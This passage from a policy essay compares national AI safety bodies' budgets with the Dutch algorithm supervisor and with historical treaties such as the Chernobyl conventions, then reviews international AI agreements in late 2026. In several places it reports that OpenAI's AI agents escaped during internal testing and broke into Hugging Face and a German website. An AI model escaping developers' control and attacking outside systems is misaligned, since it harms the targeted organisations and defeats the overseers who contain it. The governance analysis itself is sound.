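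Enforcing existing law would still require the technical knowledge that a testing body can supply. This may be why a committee whose members disagree about much else unanimously supported a bill for the centre.

### Britain and the European Union

AISI has had a larger and steadier budget than the American centre. It had about £66 million a year by 2025. In November 2026, ABC News reported that the American centre's $10 million was about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies that AISI had roughly $80 million. The £100 million of 2023 was initial funding for more than one year, so the later annual figures don't indicate a cut. If Congress granted the full request for 2027, the American centre would still have about a third as much as AISI.

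Britain's multi-year budgets help explain the stability. The 2025 spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets until spring 2029, before the break-ins were known. This protects AISI but makes it harder to expand quickly. AISI's main weakness is legal, because the government created it without a statute and it has depended on developers' consent for early access to their models. A developer could reduce AISI's capacity by withdrawing consent, even if AISI's budget stayed the same.

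The European Union, by contrast, started with a law, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The European Commission set up an AI Office to supervise the most powerful general-purpose models. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, policy officials and people who promote the use of AI. Only some of them test models or study their dangers, so the total is a poor guide to how well the office could investigate an incident like the one at OpenAI.

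The act's timetable let the Commission gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose models without a new vote during the news coverage, an advantage that no American proposal has yet matched. The developers' duties began in August 2025. The power to fine them was due to begin on 2 August 2026, a date that legislators had chosen two years earlier and that fell less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

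In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to as late as August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Companies had complained about the cost of compliance, and the technical standards they needed were late. The proposal came eight months before the break-ins and left the main duties on general-purpose models unchanged, so it is not evidence of how Europe responded to the break-ins. But it shows that pressure from industry can weaken a law before most of it has taken effect.

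### The Dutch algorithm supervisor

The Dutch case covers a longer period, because the government resigned in January 2021 over harm involving an algorithm. Over several years, tax officials had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many to repay everything they had received. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The tax authority had used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications its staff should check, and foreign nationality could raise an applicant's risk score.

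The next Dutch coalition promised an algorithm supervisor in its agreement of December 2021. The supervisor started work in January 2023 as a department of the Dutch Data Protection Authority, an existing independent regulator. Its planned budget was €1 million in 2023, rising to €3.6 million a year by 2026. The department coordinates the work of other regulators and publishes regular reports on the risks of algorithms and AI.

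No such department existed before the scandal, so the baseline is zero. If the money arrived as planned, the whole increase was still in place in 2026, five years after the government fell. Assuming 3% inflation, the 2026 budget of €3.6 million is worth about €3.3 million in 2023 prices, more than three times the first year's budget. This passes the three-year test, but the test was easy because the plan had the budget growing throughout that period. The harder test begins once the planned increases stop. If the budget then stays at €3.6 million while prices rise 3% a year, it will lose about 14% of its value by 2031.

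Several conditions that protected other programmes were present. The supervisor joined a regulator that already had staff, a legal basis and powers under data protection law. The coalition had written its promise into a formal agreement. The state also ran the system that had caused the harm, just as the British state ran the hospitals hit by WannaCry. The scandal stayed in the news for years because the government was still compensating the families.

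The Netherlands set aside more than €5 billion to compensate the victims, and the supervisor's full annual budget is less than 0.1% of that amount. The families had a right to the money, and nobody knows how much harm a supervisor would have prevented. But a supervisor would probably pay for itself if it made a repeat even slightly less likely.

The Dutch scandal is an imperfect precedent for the break-ins of 2026. It had thousands of identifiable victims, whereas most of the agents' targets were organisations that suffered little lasting damage. The algorithm was also only part of the cause. A parliamentary inquiry criticised ministers, officials, legislators and judges, because the law required harsh repayments and the courts upheld them for years. A supervisor of algorithms might have caught the use of nationality in the risk model, but it could not have changed the law that imposed ruinous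 debts for small errors on a form.

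## When incidents lead governments to work together

The British and American testing bodies can examine a foreign AI model once its developer has released it, but they cannot make a foreign company isolate its tests or make another government pass on a warning. A bigger budget would not change this, because the decision belongs to another state, which may refuse to sign an agreement even if it would gain from one.

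### Why each country may wait for the other

Suppose countries A and B are each deciding whether to impose strict safeguards on their AI developers. Safeguards cost the country that adopts them $6 billion in spending and slower development. They prevent $4 billion of damage in each country, because an escaped AI agent can attack computers anywhere. The table uses these invented figures to show each country's gain or loss in billions of dollars.

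| | B adopts safeguards | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts safeguards | A +2, B +2 | A −2, B +4 |
| A does not | A +4, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

If governments A and B both adopt safeguards, each avoids $8 billion of damage at a cost of $6 billion. But A is $2 billion better off without safeguards whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So neither adopts them, although each would have gained $2 billion if both had.

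Rivalry makes agreement harder. If a country that acts alone also loses a $3 billion commercial or military lead to its rival, its loss rises to $5 billion and the rival's gain rises to $7 billion.

An agreement can change these figures. Suppose countries with safeguards restrict trade with any country that has none, costing that country $3 billion. Without the rivalry, B would then gain $1 billion by staying out while A acts, less than the $2 billion it would gain by joining. Each country does best to adopt safeguards if it expects the other to do so, and inspections or regular contact can provide that reassurance. With the rivalry, the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion to have the same effect.

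*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a similar problem among AI companies. When one company prepares for a crisis, everyone benefits, but that company bears the cost. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to invest together to avert a simulated climate disaster. When they were unsure where the danger point was, investment collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Governments face this uncertainty with AI, since nobody knows how capable a system must be before losing control of it would be catastrophic.

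Some cooperation avoids the problem because each side gives up little and benefits regardless of what the other does. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make this case for safety research in the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including China and the United States. One of the priorities is shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI. The Singapore Consensus makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, and the exception could be large, because a good test of a model's hacking ability may also help someone train a model to hack better.

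### What governments agreed after earlier incidents

| Event | Main international result | Binding duties | Staff or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | Maintain the link | Operators at both ends |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Voluntary reviews and guidelines | None | Existing agency staff, visiting experts |
| Ozone hole, reported 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Cut production and use of listed chemicals | Secretariat, and a fund since 1991 |
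| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two conventions, 1986 | Warn other states, answer requests for help | Existing agency staff |
| SARS, 2003 | International Health Regulations, 2005 | Report serious outbreaks, build capacity | Existing agency staff |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Action plan, 2011 | None | Existing agency staff |

The accident at Three Mile Island in the United States harmed nobody abroad, so other governments mostly treated it as a failure of American regulation. Several sent observers or reviewed their own plants. In 1982, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, began sending expert teams to inspect reactors, but only at the host country's invitation. In 1984 and 1985, it also published voluntary guidelines on warning neighbours about a radioactive release and helping them deal with it.

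Chernobyl was far worse. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, killing about 30 people within months and spreading radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, detected the radiation on 28 April. No treaty required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted one convention on early notification and another on assistance.

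The drafters could work that quickly partly because they had the guidelines from 1984 and 1985. A non-fatal accident had therefore helped prepare treaties that governments accepted only after a deadly one. The notification convention also covers accidents that may send dangerous radiation across a border but have not yet done so. It requires each member to keep a contact point available at all times, so an international agreement can protect a small part of national capacity from budget cuts.

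The ozone hole had killed nobody when British scientists reported it in May 1985. Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. Two months before the report, governments had signed a convention that committed them to little more than research and cooperation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added limits on CFC production and use, which members later tightened into a near-total ban.

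The payoffs in the ozone case differed from those of countries A and B for two reasons. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which worked like the penalty in the example. American officials also estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country followed. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, could expect to sell substitutes, so it came to support international limits.

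The protocol's fund, which helps poorer countries replace the chemicals, has one of the best financial records of any response to a non-fatal incident. Governments agreed on $240 million for 1991 to 1993 and $965 million for 2024 to 2026, an increase of roughly 75% after inflation. Some of the increase is for another group of chemicals, which members added to the protocol in 2016.

The Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war but caused few deaths. During the crisis, one message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took almost 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link for written messages. It took them until 1971 to agree to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

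World Health Organization members had been revising their rules on epidemics since 1995, and SARS gave them a reason to finish. The 2005 regulations require a government to report a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. They also required members to build the capacity to detect and contain outbreaks, but provided no dedicated funding, and most countries missed the 2012 deadline. Covid-19 led to a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States did not take part.

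### Five conditions for an agreement

Researchers who study warning shots in AI have drawn five conditions from cases like these. An incident seems more likely to lead to an international agreement when:

- an institution already exists with technical expertise and enough standing to bring rival governments together
- the cause is clear
- the harm crosses borders
- the main governments have compatible interests
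- a workable solution is ready.

Conditions favored cooperation after Chernobyl. The IAEA had members on both sides of the Cold War and a text to start from, and nobody could seriously dispute where the radiation came from. The WannaCry cyberattack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, but Chatham House found that it led to minimal international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

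Chatham House adds that the harm should affect all the major powers about equally, so that none sees an advantage in another's trouble. Its example is the 2008 financial crisis, when banks failed in many rich countries at once and governments turned an existing forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board, which still monitors the financial system. Poorer countries, however, had little say in rules that affected them.

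Other cases fit the conditions less well. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The Cuban missile crisis threatened enormous harm across borders but caused little. The Fukushima accident had a clear cause and known remedies, and an experienced agency already existed, yet governments adopted only a non-binding plan. Perhaps too little harm crossed borders, or the treaties adopted after Chernobyl had already filled the most obvious gaps.

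Compatible interests are also hard to recognise in advance. The Reagan administration generally opposed regulation, so few observers in 1981 would have expected it to push for a strong environmental treaty. As with policy windows, analysts may infer compatible interests from the agreement those interests are supposed to explain.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem, as it was in the studies of regulation after crises. The researchers chose well-documented incidents that people often cite in debates about AI, which favours those that led to famous treaties. There are also too few cases. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so half a dozen events can't show which condition mattered or whether some combination did.

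In January 1978 Kosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Nobody died. The satellite's owner was obvious, the harm had crossed a border, and a UN committee on outer space and a treaty on liability for damage already existed. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed, but the UN did not adopt principles for nuclear-powered satellites until 1992, and they were not binding. Similar outcomes may be common among less famous incidents that never come up in the AI debate.

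Governments can also agree without an incident. They signed treaties on Antarctica in 1959 and outer space in 1967 before a disaster had occurred in either place. In most of the cases, governments seem to have moved faster when they already had a forum and a draft. That makes preparation worthwhile, though we can't infer from it how likely an agreement is.

### AI agreements by December 2026

The AI break-ins of July 2026 met some of these conditions. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the basic cause was clear. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website, but the damage abroad was slight. Developers knew how to better isolate and monitor tests, but governments had not agreed on a standard for this. No institution had the IAEA's combination of technical staff and acceptance by rival powers.

 

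The closest existing body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a loose group of national institutes. Governments founded it in 2024, before the break-ins, and China is not a member. It has run joint tests of models, but they depend on the staff and money each member gives its own institute. It can't require a developer to hand over a model or a member to report an incident.

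On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories and notes that others may still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

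Some of the commitments address what went wrong in July. Developers promise a way to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use, which is where OpenAI's agents escaped. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They commit to information sharing, reporting and early-warning systems for incidents, but in the details they only recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information on serious ones and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration creates no secretariat, budget or deadline, and the French group CeSIA complained that it is too weak to be effective.

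In a separate arrangement, the United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides also to exchange methods for testing models before release. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

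Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but no military commitment. The idea predates the break-ins, since Xi had agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

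The US and China remained rivals throughout. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also told the leaders at the meeting that he opposed global AI rules.

Four days later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to spend no more than a year developing a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor would have to pursue the proposal. A binding version is unlikely soon because the United States opposes global rules.

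| Arrangement | Staff | Money | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government institutes | Members' own | Members' own | None that bind members |
| Paris Call | None announced | None announced | Voluntary promises without deadlines |
| US–China incident channel | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No published rule on when to send an alert |
| Shenzhen commitment on military AI | None announced | None announced | Spoken, according to Bessent |
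| UN framework | None yet | None yet | None yet |

Governments adopted two binding conventions within five months of the Chernobyl accident. Almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, they had a declaration and the outline of a hotline. The comparison is a little unfair, because Chernobyl killed people and contaminated other countries. The hotline may still prove valuable, as the nuclear hotline operated for eight years before the United States and the Soviet Union added a duty to report accidents. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

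The US–China arrangement also leaves out every other country. If American AI agents took over another German website, it would not oblige anyone to tell the German government.

### What a shared response plan would contain

Mengesha finds three elements common to emergency management in nuclear safety, public health and infrastructure protection: a prior commitment to notify others, procedures that work together, and a permanent place to share information and decide what to do. To provide these for AI, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a list of possible crises, chosen by an independent panel. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, check them for gaps and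 test them in drills.

An entry might cover an AI agent that escapes from a developer in one country and enters a hospital network in another. These details are invented:

- **Trigger:** the developer finds that the agent has reached an outside computer, whether or not it has done damage.
- **Developer:** stop the agent, preserve its records and tell its own government within two hours.
- **Government:** tell the other country's duty officer within another two hours and name an engineer the hospital can call.
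- **Cloud company:** cut off the agent's rented computers when the developer or government asks.

Comparing the plans could reveal that the cloud company would wait for a court order while everyone else expected it to act within minutes. The idea is appealing mainly because it can expose such mismatches before a crisis, and it doesn't require governments to agree on how likely that crisis is.

Companies have reasons to resist precise triggers, which limit their freedom to decide later. A trigger set too low also causes false alarms that make people ignore it. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or access to public computers, and making companies forfeit a bond if they fail to act as promised. Nobody has tried the registry, so its benefits are theoretical.

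The incentives would also be harder to apply between states, because no authority can keep a bond from China or America the way a national authority can keep a company's. Governments would probably hide plans that exposed weaknesses in their defences, and a rival could study any that they shared. China and America might more realistically start by agreeing on a short list of incidents to report to each other, naming a contact office on each side and holding regular drills. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could choose those offices.
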